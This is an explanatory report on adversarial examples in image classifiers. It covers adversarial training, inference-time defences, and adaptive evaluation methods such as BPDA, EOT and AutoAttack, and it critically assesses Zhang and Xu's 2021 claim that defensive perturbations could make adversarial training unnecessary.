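# Can defensive perturbations at inference replace adversarial training?

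## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and defences at inference

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. Changes too small for a person to notice can make it assign the wrong label. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which developers train the network on pictures altered in this way. In *Improving Transformation-based Defenses against Adversarial Examples with First-order Perturbations*, Zhang and Xu (2021) instead made a small correction to each picture when the classifier was used, which takes less computation than changing the network. They wrote that adversarial training "could be unnecessary if proper perturbations are applied to adversarial examples", but described this prospect as promising rather than proven.

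An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. For a picture x that the classifier correctly labels y, an adversarial example is a picture x′ that differs from x by at most ε and that the classifier gives a different label. The limit ε is called the attacker's budget. Most papers measure the difference by the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ distance), on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). The most common budget is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Some experiments use straight-line distance (ℓ2) instead of ℓ∞.

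A robustness claim means little unless it states how much the attacker may change the input. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change each one by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey, and no classifier can do better than guessing.

### Why tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the explanation of adversarial examples that most later work starts from. It needs only a linear classifier, which separates two classes by a score w·x, the sum of the pixel values after each is multiplied by a weight. If the attacker adds a change η, the score becomes w·x + w·η. When each pixel value can change by at most ε, the attacker raises the score most by adding ε to every pixel value with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every one with a negative weight. The contributions don't cancel, so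 the score rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of pixel values.

Most experiments on this subject use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all. Suppose the weights have size 0.05 and the budget is 8/255. Changing one value by the full budget then moves the score by only about 0.0016, but changing all of them can move it by 8/255 × 0.05 × 3,072, or about 4.8. If the score is the log-odds of one class against the other, as in logistic regression, a shift of that size can take the classifier from 92% confidence in the right answer to 92% confidence in the wrong one.

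Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because its contributions mostly cancel. If each pixel value moves up or down by 8/255 with equal probability, the score in this example typically shifts by about 0.09. Goodfellow and colleagues also found a difference in training. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples, a network trained with random noise on its inputs misclassified 86.2%, and one trained on adversarial examples misclassified 17.9%. A defender who wants to cancel an attack on a linear classifier by adding a change of similar size also has to choose the direction of that change, because random noise will hardly move the score back.

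Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though nonlinear, behave linearly enough to be vulnerable to small perturbations, because designers favour components that are nearly linear and so easy to train. In one demonstration, they changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large network of the time, gave to a photograph by altering each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

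### Making adversarial examples and training on them

In a network there is no single list of weights to read the direction from, but the gradient does the same job. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that grows as the network with weights θ gives the correct label y a lower probability. The gradient of L with respect to the picture, written ∇ₓL, shows for each pixel value which direction raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same 2014 paper, takes one full-sized step that way:

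x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

For a linear classifier this is the best possible attack. For a network it is only a good guess, because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size. If a pixel value differs from the original by more than ε, the projection Π moves it back to the ε limit. Zhang and Xu, for instance, ran PGD with ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and 10, 50 or 200 iterations. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label runs a targeted version, which lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

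PGD raises the loss step by step, so it can stop at a low local maximum. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much this matters by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar loss values. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. Their evidence came only from plain networks with no defence in front of them.

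The same paper put adversarial training in the form that researchers still use:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the change δ within the budget that increases the loss the most for a given picture. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses weights that keep the loss after that change low on average (E) over the training pictures. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the developer runs a few steps of PGD on each batch of pictures (seven in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues) and then takes an ordinary training step on the results. Because the weights keep changing, the attack has to start afresh every time, which accounts for most of the extra computation. Once trained, the network runs like any other, with one pass per picture and no randomness,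 so the same picture always gives the same output.

### Defences that act at inference

An inference-time defence leaves the trained weights alone, or adjusts them only temporarily, and does its work when a picture arrives. Most such defences fit one formula:

F(x) = f(T(x))

The defence wraps around a classifier, f. T is a transformation that should preserve a picture's content. It may add a defensive perturbation, as Zhang and Xu do with small changes computed from the network's own gradients. It may also purify the picture by passing it through a denoiser or a generative model, or randomize it, say by cropping and resizing it differently each time. Many defences combine these methods. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, also include methods that adjust weights or internal activations for each input, which fit the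 formula only loosely.

T is appealing because a developer can put it in front of a classifier already in use without retraining anything, although each prediction then takes longer.

But F is a new classifier with adversarial examples of its own. Even if T repairs an x′ that fools f, there may be another picture within the same budget that f classifies correctly until T alters it. A test that uses only pictures that fool f cannot find it. f may also have been adversarially trained, in which case some or all of F's robustness may come from f.

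### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker can only submit images and see the output probabilities or just the labels. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and uses it on another. This often works, since different networks tend to fail on the same examples, but it is usually weaker than an attack computed on the target itself. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 86.0% accuracy against seven-step PGD computed on a normally trained copy, and 50.0% when they computed the attack on the network itself.

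The main question about an attack on an inference-time defence is whether it took account of T. In an oblivious attack, the attacker ignores T, computes the attack on f and then submits the result to F. An adaptive attack targets the whole of F. The term "white-box" does not specify which kind of attack was used, because an attacker can have every weight of f and still ignore T. According to the checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), the threat model should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. For randomized defences, the usual convention is that the attacker knows how T draws its random numbers but not which ones it will draw.

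A defence can score much higher under an oblivious attack than under an adaptive one. Croce and colleagues used a small budget of 2/255 to retest a published defence that corrects a network's internal activations at inference. The defence's inventors had argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible. Without the defence, the network classified none of the attacked pictures correctly (0% robust accuracy). With it, the network scored 34.5% under an oblivious PGD attack of 20 steps. The score fell to 9.5% when the same 20 steps used a gradient that roughly accounted for the defence, and to 5.6% under a stronger variant of PGD.

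### Getting a gradient through the defence

A PGD-style adaptive attack needs the gradient of F, but T often interferes with it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, say that a defence obfuscates gradients if it makes them useless to an attacker while adversarial examples still exist. They distinguish shattered gradients (T includes a step such as rounding, which has no useful derivative), stochastic gradients (T is random, so one gradient reflects only one draw) and vanishing or exploding gradients (T runs a long loop, and the derivative becomes tiny or huge as it is propagated back). Of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of those completely and one partially. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark in which AI agents try to break published defences,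 still lists gradient masking and obfuscation as the most common reasons for incorrect robustness claims.

Their remedy for shattered gradients is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real T forwards, but when computing the gradient replaces it with something simple. Since T(x) is close to x, the simplest choice is to treat T as if it did nothing:

∇ₓL(θ, T(x), y) ≈ ∇_z L(θ, z, y), evaluated at z = T(x)

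Each step of the attack is then slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but the errors tend not to matter in the long run. They can matter a great deal when T is a long or elaborate computation. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) tested a purifier called DISCO, which scored 47.18% under BPDA but zero when they differentiated through the defence itself.

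For random defences the tool is expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker draws K versions of the transformation, t₁ to t_K, and averages their gradients:

∇ₓE[L(θ, t(x), y)] = E[∇ₓL(θ, t(x), y)] ≈ (1/K) · Σₖ ∇ₓL(θ, tₖ(x), y)

Averaging over several random draws steers the attack towards changes that do harm whichever draw comes up. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then removes it with a diffusion model, a generative model trained to undo noise. Under 20-step PGD, DiffPure scored 69.04% with one draw per step and 55.96% with ten. Using ten draws takes ten times as much computation, which is one reason why evaluations of slow, random defences so often use too few.

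Several signs suggest that an attack failed because it lacked a good gradient, not because the model is robust. One-step attacks may beat iterative ones, or black-box attacks may beat white-box ones, even though a white-box attacker has more information and should never do worse. Attacks with no limit on perturbation size may also fail to bring accuracy down to zero.

### Why AutoAttack can overrate these defences

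Many papers report robustness under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and Square, a black-box random search. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. On 49 models with fixed computation, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, and for 13 the difference exceeded ten percentage points. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for new defences.

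Randomness can weaken AutoAttack in several ways. Its PGD components start with large steps and halve them when too few recent steps have raised the loss. If T is random, the loss also goes up and down by chance, and *ADBM* (2024), a paper on diffusion purifiers, suggests that the step size may then shrink unnecessarily. AutoAttack also accepts an image as adversarial after a single wrong answer, although the next draw may well give the right one. *AutoAttackFix*, a modified version of the code by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), tests each candidate 20 times and keeps the one with the lowest accuracy, which raised the attack's success on diffusion purifiers by up to ten points. FAB's images lie almost exactly on the boundary between two labels, so any small variation can restore the correct label. Croce and Hein therefore left FAB out of their own tests of randomized models, where they also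 averaged 20 gradients per step.

In *ADBM*'s comparison, plain PGD was clearly stronger than AutoAttack even when both averaged over 20 draws per step. Lee and Kim found a large gap on a randomized purifier called ADP, whose accuracy was 59.53% under AutoAttack and 33.48% under PGD with EOT. Croce and colleagues had measured 33.7% in a separate evaluation, whereas the original ADP paper reported 69.71%.

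Defences that optimize at inference have gradients that are hard to compute, so evaluators often run AutoAttack on the underlying model and test the defence on the resulting pictures. But AutoAttack returns the original picture when it fails to fool a model, so if the underlying model is already robust, most of the "attacked" pictures are clean. This inflated the score of SODEF, a defence that adds a layer based on differential equations to an adversarially trained network. The network alone scored 53.9%, and SODEF scored 60.9% on pictures transferred from AutoAttack. When Croce and colleagues instead transferred pictures that raised the loss as far as possible, whether or not they had fooled the network, SODEF scored 52.2%, slightly below the network alone. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, excludes models that are random or that optimize during inference because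 its standard tests are unreliable for them.

### Measured robustness is an upper bound

True robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that no change within the budget can make the model misclassify. An evaluation measures the share for which one particular attack found no such change. Because the attack may miss some adversarial examples, the measured figure is equal to or higher than the true one, and a stronger attack can lower it. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty, with the same weights and budget. A lower bound on robustness requires a proof, which randomized smoothing (a majority vote over many noisy copies of a picture) can supply, usually for smaller budgets.

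Some upper bounds are looser than others, though. An adversarially trained network has no T to hide its gradients, and standard attacks seem to give fairly tight bounds. AutoAttack lowered the figure reported for a model by Mądry and colleagues from 47.04% to 44.04%. For inference-time defences, the drops are often tens of points, and each defence may need its own attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks, and no single strategy would have worked on all of them. *ADBM* accordingly uses AutoAttack for adversarially trained models and PGD with EOT for purifiers. This is fairer than running one attack on both, although it leaves more room for error in the purifiers' results.

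## What adversarial training achieves and what it costs

An ordinary network misclassifies almost every attacked picture, but adversarial training can make it get most of them right. In April 2026, the top network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for attacks with a budget of 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. The ordinary network listed for comparison had a robust accuracy of 0% and a clean accuracy of 94.78%.

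The top network came from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It is a WideResNet-94-16, a convolutional network with 94 layers and, judging by the sizes of shallower WideResNets, roughly 365 million weights. Its training set combined CIFAR-10's photographs with 300 million synthetic images.

MeanSparse is in second place. It adds a fixed operation to the internal activations of the same trained network. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been a record, but an attack that used BPDA to get a gradient through the added operation lowered this to 73.10%, slightly below the unmodified network. RobustBench ranks entries by the lowest figure anyone has found, so the unmodified network stays first.

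On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual budget is 4/255. In May 2026, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) listed a best robust accuracy of 59.68%, achieved by Swin-L, a transformer with about 197 million weights and a clean accuracy of 78.62%. Its developers combined adversarial training with masked image modelling, in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of pictures. The table doesn't include the largest training runs, such as a giant transformer trained on web-scale data that beat earlier ImageNet records under AutoAttack by 11.4 points.

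### Training compute

Each attack step needs its own gradient, so training with N steps per picture typically takes about N times as long as ordinary training, as Wong, Rice and Kolter point out in *Fast Is Better Than Free* (2020). Ten steps are now common. Bartoldson and colleagues put the computation for a ten-step training iteration at nine times that of an ordinary one, and *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of ways to fine-tune existing networks for robustness, puts it at ten times. Fine-tuning shortens the training but doesn't reduce this multiplier.

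Wong and colleagues reduced the computation needed for adversarial training by using the one-step FGSM attack, started from a random point within the perturbation budget. Each pass through the training data then takes roughly twice the computation of standard training. With other speed-ups, they trained a CIFAR-10 network in 12 minutes that reached 46.06% accuracy against a 50-step PGD attack. Seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups took 69 minutes and reached 50.69%.

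But the one-step method depends on its random start. Without it, robust accuracy was zero because the network had learned to resist only the one-step attack. Wong and colleagues call this failure catastrophic overfitting. More recent one-step methods have not raised the scores much. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), the best of four reached 42.43% under AutoAttack. Plain FGSM training produced a network with 84.89% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, so testing only on clean images would not have revealed the failure.

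The best scores require far more computation, with the record CIFAR-10 run taking over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The developer trains the model only once, whereas an inference-time defence adds computation to every prediction. The nine defences that Croce and colleagues retested in 2022 took between 2 and 518 times as long per prediction as the underlying model.

Whether adversarial training or an inference-time defence takes less compute depends on how many pictures the network classifies. As a rough estimate, suppose that an ordinary training step takes as much compute as three predictions. The record network trained on 500 million samples with nine times the ordinary compute, so the adversarial part of its training took as much compute as about 12 billion predictions. A defence that made the same network 176 times slower, as one of the nine did to its own underlying model, would use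 that much extra compute after about 70 million pictures. The defence would take less compute for a service that classifies a few thousand pictures a day, but more for a large photo platform.

### Accuracy on ordinary pictures

Adversarial training usually makes networks less accurate on clean inputs, by an amount that depends on the baseline used for comparison. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), three transformers of increasing size reached 80.36%, 81.71% and 82.65% on clean ImageNet images after ordinary training. RobustBench lists their adversarially trained versions at 72.34%, 74.04% and 73.76%, which is eight or nine points lower. In return, the adversarially trained versions have robust accuracy between 41.78% and 47.60%.

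*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The adversarially trained models lost an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 (a harder set with 100 classes) and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of the comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average losses were 7.9, 14.0 and 8.5 points.

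These averages include networks from as far back as 2018, and the best recent ones lose less accuracy. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.65% on clean pictures, 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier of any design. However, many of the robust networks were trained on millions of additional pictures, unlike most of the ordinary ones, so even the matched comparison may understate how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on clean pictures.

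A developer can recover some of the lost accuracy by running two networks together. MixedNUTS, sixth on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, combines the outputs of an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, so it still needs adversarial training. Its clean accuracy is 95.19% and its robust accuracy is 69.71%.

### Training data

Extra pictures account for much of the progress on CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training photographs. RobustBench lists several versions of one design, WideResNet-70-16, which has 267 million weights:

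| Training pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| With extra real pictures | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| With 100 million synthetic pictures | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| With 50 million synthetic pictures from a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The first two rows come from the same 2020 paper, so the gain of almost nine points is mostly due to data. The later versions also used newer training recipes.

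The current record used 300 million synthetic pictures, or 6,000 for every original training photograph. Real photographs are hardly needed once the generator is good enough. Bartoldson and colleagues trained one network entirely on synthetic pictures, and it reached 71.7%. But a good generator for the relevant kind of picture may be hard to get in medical imaging and aerospace, which *A Guide to Robust Generalization* gives as examples of fields with little training data.

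### Changes that the training did not cover

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist the kind of change that the developer generated during training. If the training attack can move each pixel value by at most 8/255, the training data never includes a picture in which a few pixels have changed completely. An attacker with a different kind of budget can make such a picture. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, the training attacks stayed within 4/255 per pixel value, but the tests also included an ℓ1 budget of 75, which limits the sum of all the changes and would let an attacker turn 75 pixel values from black to full brightness.

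Adversarially trained networks can also do worse than ordinary ones when images change in natural ways. RobustBench's documentation includes a test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog is an unfavourable case, since adversarial training helps on average across the fifteen or so corruptions in the standard set. Still, a developer can't assume that robustness to small pixel changes carries over to other kinds of change. This gives inference-time defences a possible advantage, because a purifier trained without attacks isn't tied to one type of attack.

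### The predicted ceiling on CIFAR-10

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose quickly for some years, from the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' model to 59.53% in 2019, 65.87% in 2020 and 71.07% in 2023. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far larger networks and more data could take it. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic pictures and fitted the results to a formula:

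loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants estimated from the training runs, and B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic pictures. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving only E. Even with perfect synthetic pictures, E corresponded to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

The formula also implied that the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of data it had. A network with 79 million weights then beat it by about one point with the same training compute. But the researchers estimated that getting close to the ceiling would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs.

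The limit may be 90% rather than 100% because some attacked pictures also fool people. Three members of the team misclassified many of the 2,629 attacked test pictures that had fooled their best network. Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 correctly, average human accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted limit. The team, with GPT-4 as a fourth judge, classed 727 of the pictures as invalid because the labelled object was no longer recognizable or the picture now seemed to show something else. Without these pictures, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49%.

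The close match with the formula may be partly luck, because there were only three judges, all from the research team, and the attack targeted the network rather than the judges. But the invalid pictures show that a budget of 8/255 is sometimes enough to change what a small picture depicts. An inference-time defence that claims well over 90% robust accuracy at this budget therefore needs unusually good evidence.

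Two years later, the 73.71% record still stood on RobustBench. This fits the prediction that scaling alone would bring only slow gains, although researchers may also have lost interest in the benchmark. No entry has come close enough to 90% to test whether that is the ceiling.

### What RobustBench leaves out

Inference-time defences are mostly missing from this leaderboard because of its entry rules. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues accept only defences that meet three conditions:

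- The gradient with respect to the input is generally not zero.
- The computation is fully deterministic.
- There is no optimization loop during inference.

Rounding pixel values violates the first condition. Random cropping and diffusion purification violate the second, and a defence that searches step by step for a helpful perturbation violates the third.

RobustBench describes adaptive evaluations as very useful but slow and impossible to standardize. It argues that AutoAttack can estimate robustness accurately in most cases without them if defences follow the benchmark's restrictions. It adds that defences outside these restrictions often just obfuscate gradients, except for those with a provable guarantee.

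SODEF was added to an adversarially trained network that has 66.56% robust accuracy by itself. The combination scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but 64.20% once evaluators added attacks transferred from the underlying network.

A defence's absence from RobustBench is no evidence that it fails, but its reported score is not directly comparable with the scores there.

### Two readings of "unnecessary"

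Zhang and Xu's remark that adversarial training "could be unnecessary" has a strong reading and a weak one. On the strong reading, which can be called replacement, a developer adds an inference-time defence to an ordinary network and gets as much robustness as adversarial training would have given. To test this, researchers should compare the defended network with an adversarially trained one of similar size, using an adaptive attack on the defence. For WideResNet-28-10, a common mid-sized choice on CIFAR-10, the robust accuracy to match is 67.73%, which adversarial training reaches with synthetic images.

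On the weak reading, the defence only has to make an adversarially trained model more robust than it is alone. That would be useful, and it might spare a developer from training an even larger network. But the developer would still have to do adversarial training, so the defence would not make it unnecessary in the ordinary sense.

Croce and colleagues retested nine defences, five of which were built on models that were already robust, with scores between 49.3% and 66.6%. None of the five improved on its underlying model, and four made it slightly worse. The other four defences started from models with little or no robustness. The best of these, ADP, raised its underlying model's score from zero to 33.7%, half of what replacing adversarial training would require on CIFAR-10.

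A defence can also depend on adversarial training even if the developer never trained the classifier from scratch on attacked pictures. Some purifiers, which are separate from the classifier, learn from adversarial examples. Some defences for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, work best on a version that has been adversarially fine-tuned. This report does not count either kind as a replacement for adversarial training.

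The amount of adversarial training a defence needs may also depend on the attack budget. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tests extra computation at inference on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. At a budget of 16/255, the extra computation made a lightly fine-tuned model more robust, and even models with no adversarial training benefited. At larger budgets, the less robust models did not benefit in the same way. According to the paper, extra computation helps only while an attacked picture still resembles the model's training data. Adversarial training makes this true of more attacked pictures by adding such pictures to the training set.

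## The 2021 method behind the claim

Zhang and Xu's experiments are relevant to the stronger claim that defensive perturbations can replace adversarial training. They applied their defence to images before passing them to a network that had no adversarial training. In some tests, that network classified more attacked images correctly than an adversarially trained network did.

Zhang and Xu got the idea from pictures that had already fooled a network. Nudging such a picture towards a label the network had not chosen raised the probability of the correct label. They computed the nudge with FGSM, a one-step method also used to attack networks.

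### One prediction, step by step

When a picture x arrives, attacked or not, the defence does this:

1. It picks N labels at random.
2. For each of them, it computes one FGSM step of size α that makes the label more likely.
3. It adds the N steps together.
4. It clamps the total for each pixel value to between −μ and μ.
5. It adds the result to the picture and cuts off any values below 0 or above 1.
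6. The network, with its trained weights unchanged, classifies the new picture.

In symbols, with i running over the chosen labels:

T(x) = clip( x + Π( Σᵢ ηᵢ ) ), where ηᵢ = −α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, i))

The minus sign makes each step lower the loss for label i, as in a targeted attack, so Zhang and Xu call this the targeted variant. They also tried an untargeted variant, in which each step presumably raises the loss for its label instead. In most experiments they used the targeted variant with N = 9, α = 4/255 and μ = 8/255, which lets the defender change each pixel value by as much as the attacker can.

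Each of the nine steps moves a pixel value up or down by 4/255, unless its gradient is exactly zero. Because nine is odd, the steps can't cancel out. Five steps up and four down leave a total of +4/255. Six up and three down give +12/255, which the clamp cuts to +8/255, and more lopsided splits are also cut to 8/255. The defence therefore moves the value by either 4/255 or 8/255, unless it reaches black or full brightness first. If each step were equally likely to go up or down, the two sizes would be about equally common and the average move would be 6/255, three quarters of the attacker's budget.

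The directions are not coin flips, though. Suppose that the network is almost certain of label c, and write zₖ for the score it gives label k before it turns scores into probabilities. For any other label i,

−∇ₓL(θ, x, i) ≈ ∇ₓzᵢ − ∇ₓz_c

Each step therefore raises the score of one other label and lowers the score of c. Only the part that lowers c's score is the same in every step, so it builds up in the sum. As a result, the sum mostly pushes the picture away from the network's current prediction.

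On CIFAR-10 the random choice of labels hardly matters, because nine different labels leave out only one of the ten. If the defence also excludes the predicted label, as the original observation suggests, only one set of nine is possible, so the choice isn't random. On CIFAR-100, by contrast, nine labels are less than a tenth of the total.

Zhang and Xu tuned these settings by accuracy on images attacked with ten-step PGD. Accuracy rose as N went from one to nine on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then levelled off or fell on CIFAR-100. Computing each defensive perturbation with several steps instead of one made the results worse. They suspected that multi-step perturbations were strong enough to act as new attacks.

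The defence needs one forward pass through the network, nine backward passes and a second forward pass, or about eleven times the computation of an ordinary prediction. Zhang and Xu point out that the nine gradients can be computed in parallel, which reduces the delay but not the total computation.

### Results on attacked pictures

Zhang and Xu compared two ways of training ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The first was Mixup, in which the network learns from blends of two pictures and has to predict the same blend of their labels. Mixup involves no attacks, so a network trained this way is a fair test of whether defensive perturbations can replace adversarial training. The second was interpolated adversarial training (IAT), which combines Mixup with adversarial training. Half of each IAT batch consisted of pictures attacked with ten steps of untargeted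 PGD at 8/255.

The test attacks were PGD with the same budget and 10, 50 or 200 steps, in targeted and untargeted versions. Zhang and Xu tried their defence alone and together with older inference-time defences. The best partner for the Mixup network was a defence by Guo and colleagues that crops and resizes each picture at random. These are the accuracies under 200 steps of PGD:

| Network and defence | CIFAR-10, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-100, targeted | CIFAR-100, untargeted |
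|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup, no defence | 1% or less | 3.1% | 1% or less | 5.2% |
| Mixup, random cropping | 48.9% | 28.3% | 26.1% | 10.5% |
| Mixup, Zhang and Xu's method | 63.1% | 31.7% | 33.8% | 14.3% |
| Mixup, both together | 79.8% | 56.2% | 51.7% | 32.9% |
| IAT, no defence | 61.9% | 42.5% | 49.8% | 24.0% |
| IAT, best inference-time defence | 76.6% | 69.3% | 57.4% | 48.4% |

The remark that adversarial training "could be unnecessary" rests on the first column, where the Mixup network with both defences scored 79.8%, above the 61.9% of IAT alone and 3.2 points above IAT with the best inference-time defence. Zhang and Xu believed they were the first to beat purely adversarially trained models with inference-time defences alone.

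The other columns support the remark less well. On untargeted attacks, the Mixup network still beat IAT alone, but once both networks had inference-time defences, IAT led by 13.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 15.5 on CIFAR-100. On targeted CIFAR-100 attacks, the Mixup network led IAT alone by only 1.9 points, which is within the sampling error because the IAT figure comes from 1,000 test images.

An attacker who only wants a wrong answer would choose the untargeted version and could also choose the number of steps. The lowest of the six CIFAR-10 scores for the Mixup network with both defences is 50.5%, under ten steps of untargeted PGD. IAT's lowest score without any defence is 42.5%, which was low even in 2021, since a larger adversarially trained network had reached 65.87% the year before.

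The gradients seem to matter beyond just disturbing an attack. When Zhang and Xu added plain Gaussian noise to random cropping, accuracy on the targeted 200-step attack rose from 48.9% to 63.3%. Random rotation gave 63.2%, and their own perturbations gave 79.8%. Noise therefore accounts for a little under half of the gain, and the choice of direction accounts for the rest.

Oddly, longer attacks did less damage. With both defences, the Mixup network scored 74.1% after 10 steps of targeted PGD, 78.0% after 50 and 79.8% after 200. Zhang and Xu concluded that long attacks overfit, meaning the perturbation fits one exact picture so closely that a small shift undoes it. This may well be true of the perturbations they tested, but an attacker who can run 200 steps can also stop after 10, so the 74.1% is a better measure of the defence than the 79.8%.

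### Lower accuracy on clean pictures

The results on unattacked pictures are harder to reconcile with the claim. These are the accuracies with Zhang and Xu's method used alone:

| Defence | CIFAR-10, Mixup | CIFAR-10, IAT | CIFAR-100, Mixup | CIFAR-100, IAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 89.7% | 74.2% | 64.7% |
| Targeted variant | 61.2% | 75.3% | 8.3% | 47.4% |
| Untargeted variant | 87.1% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 65.1% |

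With the targeted variant, the Mixup network classified 8.3% of clean CIFAR-100 pictures correctly. It did better on attacked pictures in all six tests, scoring between 9.2% and 33.8%. On CIFAR-10, it scored 61.2% on clean pictures and 63.1% on those attacked with 200 steps of targeted PGD.

A defence's true robust accuracy can't be higher than its clean accuracy, because a change of zero is within every budget and an attacker can always submit the original picture. So for the Mixup network with the targeted variant alone, true robust accuracy is at most 61.2% on CIFAR-10 and 8.3% on CIFAR-100, regardless of the figures in the attack tables. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends checking that a larger budget never makes an attack less successful, and says an attack that fails this check is probably flawed. Here, raising the budget from zero to 8/255 cut the attacker's success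 on CIFAR-100 from 91.7% to 66.2%.

It's unclear whether the same bound undermines the 79.8%, because Zhang and Xu's table of clean accuracies has no row for their method combined with random cropping. Cropping alone lowers the Mixup network's clean accuracy to 83.3%. It might also weaken the defensive perturbation, as it weakens an attack, so the 61.2% is only a rough guide to the missing figure. If the combination's clean accuracy was below 79.8%, its robust accuracy can't be 79.8%.

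The untargeted variant avoids most of this damage, and the same approximation suggests why. Raising the loss for a label that the network did not predict pushes the picture away from that label and towards the predicted one. The network then mostly keeps its prediction, which helps if the prediction is right but would probably do little for a picture that has already fooled the network. Zhang and Xu used this variant against targeted attacks on the CIFAR-100 IAT network, where it raised accuracy under 200-step PGD from 49.8% to 53.2%. The large gains on the Mixup network all came from the targeted variant, so the good clean accuracy and the good robust accuracy came from different variants.

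A developer could try to use the targeted variant only on pictures that look attacked. This would need a detector, which the attacker could also try to fool.

### An illustration with two classes

A two-class linear classifier shows how a defence can correct the classification of attacked pictures but cause clean ones to be misclassified. In the earlier linear example, a change of 8/255 in the worst direction moves the score by about 4.8. A positive score means the correct class, and a clean picture scores +2.

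An attacker who ignores the defence lowers the score to 2 − 4.8 = −2.8, so the classifier gets the picture wrong. Suppose the defence then pushes against this prediction with its full 8/255. Because the prediction is wrong, the push raises the score by 4.8, back to +2, and the classifier is right again.

The defence also pushes against the prediction when nobody has attacked the picture. The prediction is then the correct class, so the push lowers the score from +2 to −2.8 and the picture is misclassified.

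| What the attacker does | Score before the defence | Score after the defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks the underlying model | −2.8 | +2 | Correct |
| Submits the clean picture | +2 | −2.8 | Wrong |

If every test picture had a score of +2, this defence would have 100% accuracy under the oblivious attack and 0% without an attack. It would only replace one set of adversarial examples with another that includes the original pictures.

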